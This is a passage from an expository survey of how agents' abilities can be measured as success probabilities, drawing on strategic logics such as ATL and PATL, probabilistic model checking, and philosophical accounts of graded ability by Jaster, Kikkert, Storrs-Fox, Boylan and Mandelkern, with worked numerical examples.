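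A team can therefore be able to reach a goal but unable to reach an easier one. This can't happen when ability is measured by the best success probability, because any strategy that reaches the harder goal also reaches the easier one. For each of the three goals, the best joint strategy succeeds with probability 1. But if Pat and Quinn each pick one of the two codes at random, they reach the easier goal with probability 0.5. When members can't agree on a plan beforehand, the best joint strategy's success probability may greatly overestimate what they can do.

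False beliefs can help a team. Ghaderi and colleagues prove that a team is jointly able if everyone correctly believes that a certain joint plan works and believes, perhaps wrongly, that every other plan fails. If Joan and Fred both think the south entrance is closed, they will both go to the north entrance and meet. If they were told that it is open, they would lose this ability, so information can make a team less able even if each member reasons perfectly.

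### From one threshold to many turns

Probabilistic ATL (PATL), which Chen and Lu proposed in 2007, combines a probability threshold with ATL's worst-case assumption about opponents. It differs from Bulling and Jamroga's pATL. In *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments*, Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2023) define PATL's main operator so that a group can bring about a goal with probability at least d if and only if it has a joint strategy that achieves the goal with at least that probability whatever strategy the others use.

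One example is a hiring committee that votes on candidates as they appear. It follows a unanimous vote and leaves a split vote to chance. If there are three members and a split vote leads to hiring with probability 0.4, a single member can get a candidate hired with probability at least 0.4, because his yes vote rules out a unanimous no. ATL can express only that he can't guarantee her hiring. All three members together can get her hired with probability 1. A member who knows that both his colleagues will vote yes can also get her hired with probability 1, but only relative to that prediction.

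PRISM-games is a model checker for such questions, a program that tests whether a formal description of a system has a stated property. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) explains that it builds the whole game from the description, checks the property and can also produce a strategy. Its logic, rPATL, adds rewards or costs to PATL, so it can also express how low a group can keep its expected cost. According to *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020), checking an rPATL property essentially means solving two-player games. To find what a group can enforce, we treat the group as one player and everyone else as the other. This assumes that the members coordinate perfectly, so a pair like Joan and Fred would count as able to meet.

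We calculate this by backward induction, as we did for the traveller at the river, except that each step now requires solving a small game instead of picking the best action. Suppose player 1 wants r, and if he gets s there is a 0.5 chance that the players have one more round. In the last round he can guarantee himself a 0.5 chance of success. In the first round, a success is therefore worth 1 to him and a failure is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. His best strategy is again to choose by tossing a fair coin, which gives him 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625.

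We may not know that the chance of another round is exactly 0.5. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) allows each such probability to lie anywhere in an interval, which might be estimated from data. It treats nature as an extra player who picks the values that are worst for the group. If the chance of another round is between 0.3 and 0.6, nature picks 0.3 and player 1 can secure only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.575. For contests between two opposed players, He and Parker prove that it makes no difference whether nature picks before or after the players choose. They built the method into PRISM-games. They aim for guarantees such as that a drone will safely reach its target with probability at least 0.95 whatever other aircraft do.

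He and Parker also show how to include failure in the cost. If the cost is what an agent spends until it reaches its target, they make the cost infinite in any future where the agent never arrives. This prevents a skipper who stays in harbour from scoring well for cheap delivery, which she could do under Werner's definition of expected ability.

A threshold can apply to each step instead of to the whole course of events. *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines a logic that can express, for example, that a group is able at every step to stay in a safe region with probability at least 0.9. It also shows that PATL can't express this. A group whose chance of staying safe is exactly 0.9 at each step meets this threshold, but its chance of staying safe for ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

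### Others with goals of their own

Other agents often pursue their own goals rather than trying to stop us or following a fixed pattern. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) extends rPATL to such cases with Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. If there are several, the method looks for one with the highest total payoff across all players.

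Two couriers can each take a main street or a narrow alley. The street gets a courier there on time with probability 0.7. The alley gets him there on time with probability 1 if he has it to himself, but only 0.2 if both take it. In the worst case for either courier, the other takes the alley, so the best chance he can guarantee himself is 0.7, by taking the street. But if one courier is in the alley, taking it just to block him would lower the other's own chance from 0.7 to 0.2. If one takes the alley and the other takes the street, neither gains by switching, and their chances are 1 and 0.7 respectively.

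There are two such equilibria, one for each courier who could take the alley, and both have a total of 1.7. A model checker can pick one and assign each courier a route. Without such help, the couriers face the same problem as Joan and Fred. If both expect to have the alley, each arrives on time with probability only 0.2.

When probabilities are uncertain, the couriers may have no equilibrium to rely on. Suppose their chance of success when they share the alley is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. If it is 0.8, both should take the alley, because that beats the street whatever the other does. If it is 0.2, they shouldn't both take it, so no pair of strategies is an equilibrium in both cases. He and Parker point out that this can happen even when each exact value has an equilibrium, so their method for such games has to check each candidate equilibrium across the whole interval.

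### Limits on memory and information

Forgetting can reduce an agent's ability even more than it did for the dazed traveller at the river. Consider a walker in fog who has to turn left at one junction and right at the next, which looks the same. If she remembers whether she has already passed a junction, she succeeds with probability 1. If she doesn't, always turning left and always turning right both fail, but turning left with probability x at every junction succeeds with probability x(1 − x), which is at most 0.25. So randomising can increase an agent's ability even when nobody is working against it.

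Finding the best random strategy is harder than it looks from this example. Belardinelli and colleagues study agents that have no memory and can't observe the full state of the system. For groups that don't randomise, their method is to guess a joint strategy and then check it. They leave the randomised case open because there are infinitely many random strategies to guess from. Finding the best one may also require optimising products of unknown probabilities, like x(1 − x), which is difficult in large systems.

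Most people have some memory but can't follow a plan that depends on every detail of the past. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues therefore consider "natural strategies" in *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024). These are ordered lists of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. They measure a strategy's complexity by the total length of its conditions, and can limit this length. The walker needs only two rules: turn left if you haven't yet passed a junction, and otherwise turn right.

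The paper's longer example is a voter who uses an electronic voting system while someone may be trying to coerce her. She follows seven rules, which tell her to scan her ballot, enter her vote, check its signature, cancel or confirm the vote depending on the result, shred the receipt, and otherwise do nothing. Each action may fail with some probability. If the system protected only voters who could follow a plan with thousands of rules, it would protect hardly anyone, even though a secure strategy existed. Limiting the complexity of strategies brings the measured ability closer to what a real voter can do.

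These assumptions also affect how hard it is to calculate an ability. Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the system. A problem in P can be solved in polynomial time, which is usually manageable. For a problem in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but finding one may take much longer. A problem in Δ₂P can be solved in polynomial time if the computer can use a solver for NP problems.

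| What we want to check | Difficulty | Result reported by |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, with full information | P | Galimullin and colleagues |
| pATL, if the others choose afresh in each state | P | Bulling and Jamroga |
| pATL, if the others choose a whole strategy at random | At least as hard as NP, and solvable with a polynomial amount of memory | Bulling and Jamroga |
| PATL, with full information | NP for both "yes" and "no" answers | Berthon and colleagues |
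| PATL, with partial information, no memory and no randomising by the group | Δ₂P | Belardinelli and colleagues |
| PATL, with natural strategies and no randomising by the group | Δ₂P | Berthon and colleagues |
| PATL, with natural strategies and randomising | At most an exponential amount of memory | Berthon and colleagues |
| PATL*, a richer version, with partial information and perfect memory | Undecidable | Belardinelli and colleagues |

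Bulling and Jamroga were surprised by their two results, because predictions in which the others keep choosing afresh need more advanced mathematics. But such predictions assign fixed odds to the others' actions in each state, so the group faces a one-player problem like the traveller's. If the others instead choose a whole strategy at random, the number of strategies to consider can be enormous.

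"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer every question of that kind. Belardinelli and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable even for a single agent. The difficulty comes from combining partial information with unlimited memory of past observations, rather than from opponents. The agent still has a best success probability, but there may be no general method for checking whether that probability reaches a given threshold. Researchers therefore often restrict the agent's memory, which makes the question answerable but may exclude the agent's best strategy.

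## Is being more able the same as succeeding more often?

Each success probability calculated so far is for one task in fixed circumstances, such as one river or one opponent, but a general ability covers many circumstances. To measure how good a driver or surgeon someone is, we must first decide which circumstances to include, then count her successes across them.

Jaster's success view does this in detail for abilities to perform actions. An agent has the ability to do something if and only if

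she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it.

Jaster calls this proportion the agent's modal success rate. If a darts player intends to hit the bullseye in 40 relevant situations and hits it in 30 of them, her rate is 0.75. The rate includes situations that never happen, so it differs from her track record, which covers only her actual attempts. A player who has thrown twice in her life and hit the bullseye both times has a perfect track record but probably a low modal success rate.

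The same formula covers general and specific ability. To measure the general ability of the cyclist with a broken leg, we let the condition of her leg vary, and she succeeds in most of the situations in which she intends to ride. To measure her specific ability, we hold the broken leg fixed, and she nearly always fails. For a general ability, we usually hold fixed something stable inside the agent, but some general abilities, such as the ability to baptise someone, depend partly on social practices.

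A woman in a coma can't intend to raise her arm. If we hold the coma fixed, there are no cases in which she intends to raise it, so her modal success rate would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Without a success rate, she can't have a sufficiently high one, so the success view correctly implies that she lacks the ability to raise her arm.

Unlike the best success probability, the modal success rate also reflects how often the agent uses her best plan. If the traveller at the river goes straight to the bridge to avoid the cold water in half the situations where she intends to cross, her modal success rate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.755.

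### How high is high enough?

For Jaster, what counts as "sufficiently high" depends on the context. In her example, someone who has driven only once or twice, and drives badly, is asked whether she can drive. She can truthfully answer "yes" if the task is to move a car across an empty car park, but "no" if it is to drive across a crowded city.

That example changes the driving conditions as well as the standard, but the standard can also change by itself. Suppose an amateur locksmith can open a certain lock within five minutes seven times out of ten. If a neighbour has locked himself out on a warm evening, it is fair to tell him that she can open it in that time. If a child is trapped behind the same door and the room is filling with smoke, she doesn't count as someone who can open it within five minutes. Her success rate is 0.7 in both cases, but the standard might be 0.5 in the first and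 0.99 in the second.

The success rate required for an ability can also be very low. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) point out that Usain Bolt is able to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, though he almost always fails when he tries. An innovative artist may produce something truly new only once or twice in a lifetime. It is also unclear which situations to count when calculating the artist's success rate, because trying may be counterproductive and the idea may come in the shower.

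Bolt's time is impressive because of how good it is, not how often he achieves it. Jaster therefore grades abilities by achievement, the quality of the performance, as well as by reliability. She combines them in what she calls a toy model:

success rate = (m × R) + (n × A).

R is the proportion of situations in which the agent succeeds, A is the average quality of her performances, and m and n are weights that depend on the context. Suppose one weather forecaster is right nine days out of ten, but is so vague that each correct forecast scores only 0.5 for quality. Another is right six days out of ten, and her correct forecasts each score 1. If we count a wrong forecast as 0, as Jaster does, the first forecaster has R = 0.9 and A = 0.45, and the second has 0.6 for both. If m and n are both 0.5, the first scores 0.675 overall and the second 0.6.

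This formula counts reliability twice, because every failure lowers both R and A. Even if we set m to 0, the score depends on how often the forecaster is right. Averaging over only the correct forecasts would separate quality from reliability and give quality scores of 0.5 and 1. Jaster is open to such changes, since she wants to show only that a rate can take quality into account.

### Reliable enough to promise

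Some contexts, such as making a promise, call for a high success rate. Alfred Mele's *Agents' abilities* (2003) distinguishes three kinds of ability: a simple ability to do something, an ability to do it intentionally, and a more reliable ability associated with promising to do it.

*Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* (Kikkert, 2022) uses Mele's term "simple ability" for the lowest kind of ability, such as that of a novice who happens to solve a Rubik's cube while blindfolded and standing on one leg. A basketball player who scores from the free-throw line six times in ten has more than simple ability, because her successes are intentional, but she would be unwise to promise that her next throw will go in.

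The first two of the three kinds don't correspond to different levels of success probability. Someone who rolls a fair die gets a number below six with probability 5/6, or about 0.83, which is well above the basketball player's 0.6. Yet few people would say that the roller got a low number intentionally. A higher success rate may make it safer to promise a result, but it doesn't make a lucky result intentional.

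### Control and availability

Kikkert argues that an agent's success can be robust in two ways, and that it can be robust in one way without the other. An agent has local control over an action if she would still succeed in slightly different circumstances. An action is globally available to her if it is open to her in a wide range of circumstances.

| | Available in few circumstances | Available in many circumstances |
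|---|---|---|
| Without local control | A novice solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded | Anyone rolls a number below six |
| With local control | A learner parks in an easy space | An experienced driver parks |

A single success rate can't measure both how often an agent succeeds and how able it is. Suppose half of all parking spaces are easy. One learner driver always succeeds in the easy spaces and always fails in the others. A second has no skill and gets into any given space half the time by luck. Both have a success rate of 0.5, but only the first can be relied on to park in an easy space.

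We could tell the two learners apart by giving a separate success rate for each kind of space, which would be 1 and 0 for the first learner and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second. Kikkert goes further and denies that local control is just a high success rate in nearby situations.

She considers a translator working through a text. Suppose it has 100 sentences and the translator gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. She then gets the whole text right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If exercising an ability required only a high success rate, such as 0.95, she could exercise her ability to translate every single sentence without exercising her ability to translate the text. Yet translating the text consists of nothing more than translating its sentences. (Kikkert adapts this from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who makes a similar argument about knowledge.)

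Kikkert concludes that to exercise an ability, an agent must succeed in all the very nearest situations. Control over every sentence in a text then gives control over the whole text, as it should, because if no sentence contains a mistake in any of those situations, neither does the text. She measures the degree of control by how far away the nearest failure is, so failures beyond that one don't affect it.

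This solution depends on what counts as "very near". Kikkert suggests the nearest situations are those at least as normal for the task as the actual one. If Jane swims a mile in very cold water, it doesn't matter whether she would have managed it if there had also been huge waves. In another example, an archer, Artemis, hits a target without knowing that the god Apollo has put force fields around all the others. Kikkert thinks she has exercised the ability to hit targets, but not the ability to hit targets in bewitched surroundings.

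Appealing to normality works well for the force fields and waves, but less well for the translator, because brief lapses of attention are normal. If situations with such lapses are among the very nearest, she doesn't exercise her ability even when she translates one sentence correctly. If they aren't, she has local control over the whole text, even though she would make a mistake in 63% of her attempts to translate it. Local control is a useful idea, but it can't replace the probability of success when small risks accumulate.

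### Failing before trying

Storrs‑Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, objects to success rates for a different reason. He discusses only specific abilities and focuses on their fallibility, meaning how liable they are to fail. The obvious definition of fallibility is how often the agent fails across the realistic situations in which they try. Someone who succeeds in nine tries out of ten would then have a fallibility of 0.1.

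He first tests the definition on Daniel, who has the same phobia as Mari and can't even try to take a red sweet. The definition gives the right result because there is no realistic situation in which Daniel tries. Jaster's view deals with the woman in a coma in the same way.

Emma's case is harder. She has no aversion, and whenever she tries to take a red sweet, she succeeds. But there is a small chance that she will get distracted or confused before she tries. This makes her ability slightly fallible, but the definition assigns it a fallibility of 0 because situations in which she doesn't try are ignored. Storrs‑Fox calls this the Graded Obstruction Problem. Jaster counts the situations in which Emma intends to take a sweet, but this doesn't help because she may get distracted before she forms the intention.

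We could add a second number for how reliably an agent forms the intention. Jaster tentatively suggests measuring this by how often the agent forms it when she has an overriding reason to. Storrs‑Fox replies with two cases about eating spinach. In the first, a man has an overriding reason to eat his spinach and is able to form the intention, but irrationally doesn't because he dislikes spinach. In the second, a man can easily form the intention on an ordinary day, but would fail to under the pressure of an overriding reason. In both cases, Jaster's measure understates how reliable the ability is.

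Storrs‑Fox's own proposal starts with the action instead of the attempt. An action is fragile if the agent was lucky to perform it. To measure this, we take the situations close to the one in which she succeeded and leave out those in which she intentionally doesn't do the thing. Then

fragility = unintentional failures / (successes + unintentional failures).

An unintentional failure can happen without any attempt. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted situations close to one in which Emma takes a sweet. She takes one in 86, gets distracted before trying in 4, and decides she doesn't want one in 10. The fragility of her action is 4/90, or about 0.04, even though none of her 86 attempts fails.

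The formula also leaves out some kinds of bad luck. If a professional golfer was nearly hit by a car on her way to the course, she is lucky to be there, but this doesn't make her putt fragile. Storrs‑Fox counts a situation as close only if what leads to the success or failure there is similar enough to what led to the actual success.

Storrs‑Fox then moves from actions to abilities by defining an ability's fallibility as the fragility of the agent's least fragile success in any realistic situation. Suppose a golfer can hole a putt with an ordinary shot, with a fragility of 0.1, or a trick shot, with a fragility of 0.8. His fallibility is 0.1, and learning the trick shot doesn't make him worse at holing the putt. But if he used the trick shot in half his attempts, his success rate would fall to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Storrs‑Fox's measure, like the best success probability, is based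 on the golfer's best method.

But it also measures him by his best circumstances. The archer from the contest hits the target with probability 0.95 on calm days and 0.7 on gusty ones. If both kinds of day count as realistic, her least fragile hit is on a calm day, and her fallibility is about 0.05 however many days are gusty. This matters less for a specific ability, where we can hold today's weather fixed, than for a general ability, where we want bad days to count too.

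### What a defender of success rates can answer

One reply is that Emma has two abilities. She is perfectly able to take a sweet once she intends to, and slightly less able to form the intention. Jaster already accepts that the ability to form an intention can be fallible. Separate figures for the two abilities can be useful, because someone who gets distracted needs different help from someone with clumsy hands. However, they don't measure how likely Emma is to end up with a sweet.

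A better reply is to count every situation except those in which Emma decides against a sweet. Her success rate is then 86/90, or about 0.96, which is 1 minus the fragility. Emma's case is therefore an objection to counting only attempts, not to success rates in general. The success probability of a strategy doesn't have this problem, because if Emma's strategy is "take a sweet when the bowl arrives", the possible futures in which she gets distracted count as failures.

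Neither formula deals well with a partial phobia. Suppose a woman with a phobia of red sweets takes one in one situation out of ten, and in the other nine she looks at the bowl and decides not to. She succeeds every time she tries, so her success rate among attempts is 1. Her nine refusals are intentional, so Storrs‑Fox's formula leaves them out and gives a fragility of 0. She seems perfectly able on both measures. But a woman who just doesn't like red sweets very much could behave in the same way. To tell the two apart, we need to know why they refuse. Storrs‑Fox could answer that the phobic woman's refusals aren't intentional, but he would need an argument that his formula doesn't supply.

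### Weighting the situations

Storrs‑Fox's fragility and Jaster's modal success rate are both proportions of possible situations, and there are usually infinitely many such situations. Jaster gives the example of her own ability to jump. If we hold only her muscles fixed, the length of each of her hairs can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many situations in which she intends to jump. There are also infinitely many in which she jumps, and dividing one infinity by the other doesn't give a meaningful proportion.

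We could measure the size of a range instead of counting what is in it, but the result depends on the scale. Suppose an archer hits the target whenever the wind is below 5 metres per second, and the relevant wind speeds go up to 20. She succeeds in 5/20 of the range, or 0.25, if we measure it by speed. But the force of the wind grows roughly with the square of its speed, so she succeeds in 25/400 of the range, or about 0.06, if we measure it by force. Both scales are reasonable, and we can't choose between them by looking at how she shoots.

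Jaster hopes that we can measure regions of possible situations by how similar the situations are to each other, an idea she takes from the philosopher John Bigelow. She admits that finding the right measure of similarity is far from trivial. If it can't be done, she would use probabilities instead. A general success rate is then an average over kinds of circumstances:

general success rate = Σ w(c) × S(c),

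where S(c) is the agent's success probability in circumstances c, and w(c) is the weight of those circumstances. The weights add up to 1.

Probabilities make the formula well defined, but we still have to choose the weights. Kikkert describes two surgeons, one more reliable in general and the other more reliable with a particular type of patient. Suppose Surgeon A succeeds with 95% of ordinary patients and 60% of high-risk ones, while Surgeon B succeeds with 90% and 85%.

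| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by how common the patients are (90% ordinary, 10% high-risk) | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915 | 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.895 |
| Both kinds weighted equally | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.875 |

A hospital manager who wants as many successful operations as possible should use the first weighting, which puts Surgeon A ahead. An examiner who thinks a good surgeon must be able to treat both kinds of patient could reasonably use the second, which puts Surgeon B ahead. The ranking changes when high-risk patients have a weight of 1/6. If the hospital starts to specialise in high-risk patients, Surgeon B could overtake Surgeon A under the manager's weighting even if neither surgeon's skill changes.

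If one surgeon were better with both kinds of patient, she would have the higher overall success rate under any weighting that we applied to both surgeons. The modal success rate doesn't guarantee this, because it counts only situations in which the agent intends to act, and different agents take on different tasks. Suppose Surgeon C succeeds with 88% of ordinary patients and 80% of high-risk ones, which is worse than Surgeon B in both cases. His rate is 0.872 if nine tenths of the patients he agrees to treat are ordinary, while hers is 0.855 if nine tenths of her patients are high-risk. To compare them fairly, we have to apply the same mix of patients to both, whichever patients each would agree to treat.

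## Is a chance of success an ability?

Someone who succeeds only one time in five may have a weak ability, or she may have no ability and occasionally be lucky. We can't decide between these descriptions from her success rate. People also say "there's a one in five chance that she can do it", which sounds as if it describes a weak ability but may mean something else.

### Weak abilities and uncertain abilities

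Suppose Nadia makes one in five of her free throws, and Omar has picked a key at random from five, only one of which fits the door in front of him. Each has a 0.2 chance of success on the next try, but only Nadia's chance is the degree of an ability, which we may know exactly. Omar either can or can't open the door with his key. We don't know which, and 0.2 is the probability that he can.

The two cases differ when Nadia and Omar try again. If Nadia's shots are independent, she scores at least once in three shots with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. Omar's chance of opening the door in three tries with the same key is still 0.2.

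We can also be uncertain about a graded ability. Petra is new to the team. Her coach thinks there is a 0.25 probability that she is a strong player, who scores nine times in ten, and a 0.75 probability that she is a weak one, who scores one time in ten.

| | Chance of success on the first try | Probability of threshold ability at level 0.9 | Chance on the second try, if the first succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
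| Nadia | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Omar | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Petra | 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.7 |

Nadia's best success probability is 0.2. Omar's is either 1 or 0 if we calculate it with full information about his key, and 0.2 is only the average over the possibilities. But we couldn't tell the difference from a single try by each of them, and much of the philosophical argument is about single tries.

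### Kenny's dart player

In the 1970s the philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that ability breaks a rule that possibility obeys. Santorio (2022), in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, credits him with the case of a dart player, here called Clem, who reliably hits the board but can't control which part of it she hits. Clem is able to hit the top half or the bottom half. Yet we wouldn't say that she is able to hit the top half, or that she is able to hit the bottom half. So this rule seems to fail:

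if an agent is able to do A or B, then it is able to do A or it is able to do B.

The possibility analysis rules this out. If Clem hits the top or bottom half in some accessible world, she hits a particular half in that world, so the analysis implies that she is able to hit that half. Kenny concluded that ability isn't a kind of possibility at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less drastic response by Mark Brown, who requires the agent to succeed in every world of some accessible set. This requirement has the same structure as guaranteed ability. Clem has a throw that hits the board in all its possible futures, but no throw that hits the top half in all its possible futures.

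Defining ability as a probability of success that meets a threshold gives the same result. Suppose Clem's aim makes no difference to where on the board the dart lands, and half her throws land in each half. Her best success probability is 1 for the board and 0.5 for each half. With a threshold of 0.9, she is able to hit the board but neither half, so the rule fails. With a threshold of 0.5, she is also able to hit each half, so the rule holds in her case.

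We can also work out how much of the rule survives in general. A strategy's chance of achieving A or B is never more than its chance of A plus its chance of B:

S(π, A or B) ≤ S(π, A) + S(π, B).

If the left side is at least c, then at least one of the two chances on the right is at least c/2. So threshold ability for "A or B" at level c guarantees threshold ability for A or for B only at level c/2. With n alternatives, the guarantee falls to c/n. If we divided Clem's board into a million small regions, her certainty of hitting the board would guarantee only that she has at least a one in a million chance of hitting some particular region.

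### Does success prove ability?

The dart player is also central to a dispute about luck. In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2024) describes Susie, a five-year-old who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Suppose one of her throws hits the bullseye.

According to one principle, success entails ability. If Susie tried to hit the bullseye and did, then she was able to. It would be odd to say that she might try and succeed but can't hit it. According to another principle, ability requires control. If Susie had said before the throw that she was able to hit the bullseye, few people would have agreed, and it is hard to see why a fluke should prove them wrong.

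The two principles conflict, since Susie succeeded without control. Both concern specific ability, on this throw.

Kenny held that ability requires control. He said he couldn't spell "seize" because he never knew whether it was an exception to the rule about "i" before "e". He guessed, and was right half the time. In his view, each correct guess was a case of doing something without being able to do it.

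Threshold ability is consistent with Kenny's view that success doesn't entail ability, provided the threshold is high enough. Susie's best success probability before the throw was 0.001, and hitting the bullseye doesn't change that. Jaster's success view gives the same result when the context requires a high success rate. We could save the principle that success entails ability by setting the threshold just above zero, because anything someone succeeds at happens in at least one possible future. But then Susie's announcement would certainly have been true, and so would anyone's claim that they can win the lottery.

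### What our options leave unsettled

Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, tries to explain why each principle is attractive. He starts from two versions of the dart case. In Fluky Dartboard, a terrible player hits the bullseye by luck. Once the dart is in the board, we have to concede that he was able to hit it on that throw. In Unreliable Dartboard, a fairly bad player is certain to hit the board, but often hits the bottom half when he aims for the top and the top half when he aims for the bottom. Before the throw, it doesn't seem true that he can hit the top or that he can hit the bottom. (The player mustn't be too consistent. If he hit the opposite half nine times in ten, he could hit the top quite reliably by aiming at the bottom.)

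Boylan makes the second case more vivid by dividing the board into a million regions. The player will certainly hit one of them, so if success entailed ability, it would be trivially true that there is a region he is able to hit on this throw. But that is an extraordinary claim to make about a bad player.

His solution comes from an old problem about the future. Suppose a ruler will toss a fair coin tonight to decide whether to fight a sea battle tomorrow. Many philosophers have thought that "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is not yet true or false, because nothing has settled the matter. If the battle takes place, though, we look back and say that the prediction was right. Boylan thinks that claims about ability behave in the same way. Before the throw, "S can do α" is

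- true if some available action would settle that S does α,
- false if every available action would settle that S doesn't do α,
- indeterminate otherwise.

When the unreliable player throws at the board, it is settled that he hits it, but not which half he hits. "I can hit the board" is therefore true, while the claim about each half is indeterminate. Joining these two claims with "or" gives another indeterminate claim, so the rule about "or" fails because it leads from a true premise to a conclusion that isn't true. After a lucky bullseye, the outcome is settled, so it is true that the player was able to hit it. "He can't hit it, but he will" is always wrong, because "he can't" is true only if all his options rule out a hit.

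This treatment is close to guaranteed ability. If the different possible futures of a strategy are what is unsettled, an ability claim is true when some strategy succeeds in all of its possible futures and false when no strategy succeeds in any. Otherwise the claim is indeterminate, whether the best success probability is 0.001 or 0.999. So, as with guaranteed ability, we can't truly say that an archer who hits the target 999 times in a thousand can hit it.

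Physics may make this problem much worse. In the blog post *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz (2021) considers the claim that quantum mechanics gives us a tiny chance of jumping 30 metres into the air whenever we try to jump. It also gives us a tiny chance of not leaving the ground. If such chances count, Boylan's account makes "I can jump 30 metres" and "I can jump 10 centimetres" both indeterminate. Schwarz raises the example as a worry for his own view, which says that one suitable possible world is enough for an ability in the weaker of his two senses of "can". He remarks that, oddly, the probabilities seem to matter.

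One way to keep the weak sense is to ignore worlds that contain a remarkable event of very low probability. On this view, a machine that throws darts at random can't hit the bullseye, but it can hit any spot on the wall that we don't find remarkable, even one just as small and unlikely to be hit. Schwarz isn't satisfied with this either, since the machine's abilities shouldn't depend on which spots interest us.

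Santorio explains the same facts by proposing that ability claims presuppose control, as "Liam will miss another rent payment" presupposes that he has already missed one. On his account, control requires that the agent's own state be enough to bring about the result, given suitable background conditions. An expert's intention to throw is enough for a hit if nobody pushes her and the wind doesn't gust. A beginner's intention isn't enough, because she also needs luck, so the claim that she is able to hit the target is neither true nor false. Santorio points out that calling the holder of a lottery ticket "unable to win" sounds just as wrong as calling her "able to win".

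### The chance that she can

Mandelkern thinks that intuitions about who "can" do what have reached a deadlock, and proposes asking how probable such claims are. In one example, Susie is about to throw at a target. It seems clearly true that she might be able to hit the bullseye, and the natural estimate of the probability that she will be able to is one in a thousand. The seminar handout *Probabilities, Free Will* (Mandelkern 2024) adds another example. Benjy dislikes going to the vet, and his owner has managed to get him into his carrier about 20% of the time. The chance that the owner can get him in for this visit seems to be 20%.

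These answers count against the control requirement. By a basic law of probability, a claim can't be more probable than another claim it entails. So if being able to hit the bullseye entailed having control over hitting it, the probability that Susie is able to hit it could be no higher than the probability that she has control. We know that she has no control, at least in any substantial sense, so both probabilities would have to be 0, but people put the probability that she is able to hit it at 0.001.

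Mandelkern thinks the problem also affects Santorio's version. If we know that Liam has never missed a rent payment, the question of how likely he is to miss another one is either confused or has the answer 0. Neither is true of the question about Susie. Boylan's treatment of the future may do better, although Mandelkern's argument also covers views like his. People readily give a probability of 0.5 to a sea battle that depends on a coin toss. Boylan has to explain how an indeterminate prediction can have that probability, and the same explanation might also show how Susie's claim can have a probability of 0.001.

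The numbers also support the principle that success entails ability. In each of Mandelkern's examples,

Pr(S can do α) ≥ Pr(S tries to do α and does it).

If trying and succeeding entails being able to, the same law of probability guarantees this pattern. The principle therefore explains the pattern well, but the pattern doesn't prove the principle, because other theories could imply the same inequality.

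Mandelkern tests whether people hear "How likely is it that she can?" as "How likely is it that she will?", using cases in which the answers should differ. Suppose Ginger makes 10% of her free throws, and there is a 20% chance that her coach will send her on to take one. The chance that she will score is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, but the chance that she can score still seems to be 0.1. If we then learn that the coach kept her on the bench, the chance that she scored is 0, but the chance that she was able to score still seems to be 0.1, though Mandelkern finds this last judgement less clear. In English, "she was able to score" often means that she did, but Hindi and French have verb forms that separate the two meanings. The Hindi and French speakers he consulted again gave 10% for the ability and 2% for the score.

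### Why the numbers favour a conditional

In these examples, the probability that the agent can do something matches the probability that it succeeds if it tries:

Pr(S can do α) = Pr(S does α, given that S tries to do α).

Mandelkern calls this the Agentive Thesis. The conditional analysis of ability explains it well. If "Susie can hit the bullseye" means "if Susie tries to hit the bullseye, she will", then both sentences should have a probability of 0.001, and they seem to. The possibility analysis doesn't fit. On that analysis, the probability that Susie can hit the bullseye should be close to 1, because we are almost certain that she hits it in some possible world.

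The explanation works only with a suitable theory of "if". On some theories, "if we toss the coin, it will land heads" means that tossing it makes heads inevitable. That is certainly false of a fair coin, so the sentence would have a probability of 0 instead of 0.5. Mandelkern takes this as a reason to reject those theories.

The thesis has exceptions, such as David, who can breathe normally but not when he tries to. Mandelkern therefore treats the match as a default and prefers the act conditional analysis. This agrees with the simpler analysis when there is only one obvious thing to try.

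The same approach explains Kenny's examples differently. Alice is about to draw a card without looking, and she wants both a red card and a black one. Kenny thinks it is false that she can draw a red card and false that she can draw a black one. Mandelkern gives each claim a probability of 0.5. On this view, one of them is true, but we can't assert either because we don't know which. If we treat Clem's throw the same way, she is able to hit one of the two halves, and the rule about "or" still holds.

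This answers Kenny better than it answers Boylan. The player shouldn't claim to be able to hit any particular one of the million regions, because that claim is almost certainly false. But on Mandelkern's approach it is certain that there is some region he can hit on this throw, so low probability can't explain why saying so sounds like a boast. Mandelkern could say that we hear it as a claim to be able to hit a region chosen in advance, which would be a much more impressive skill.

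### What kind of evidence this is

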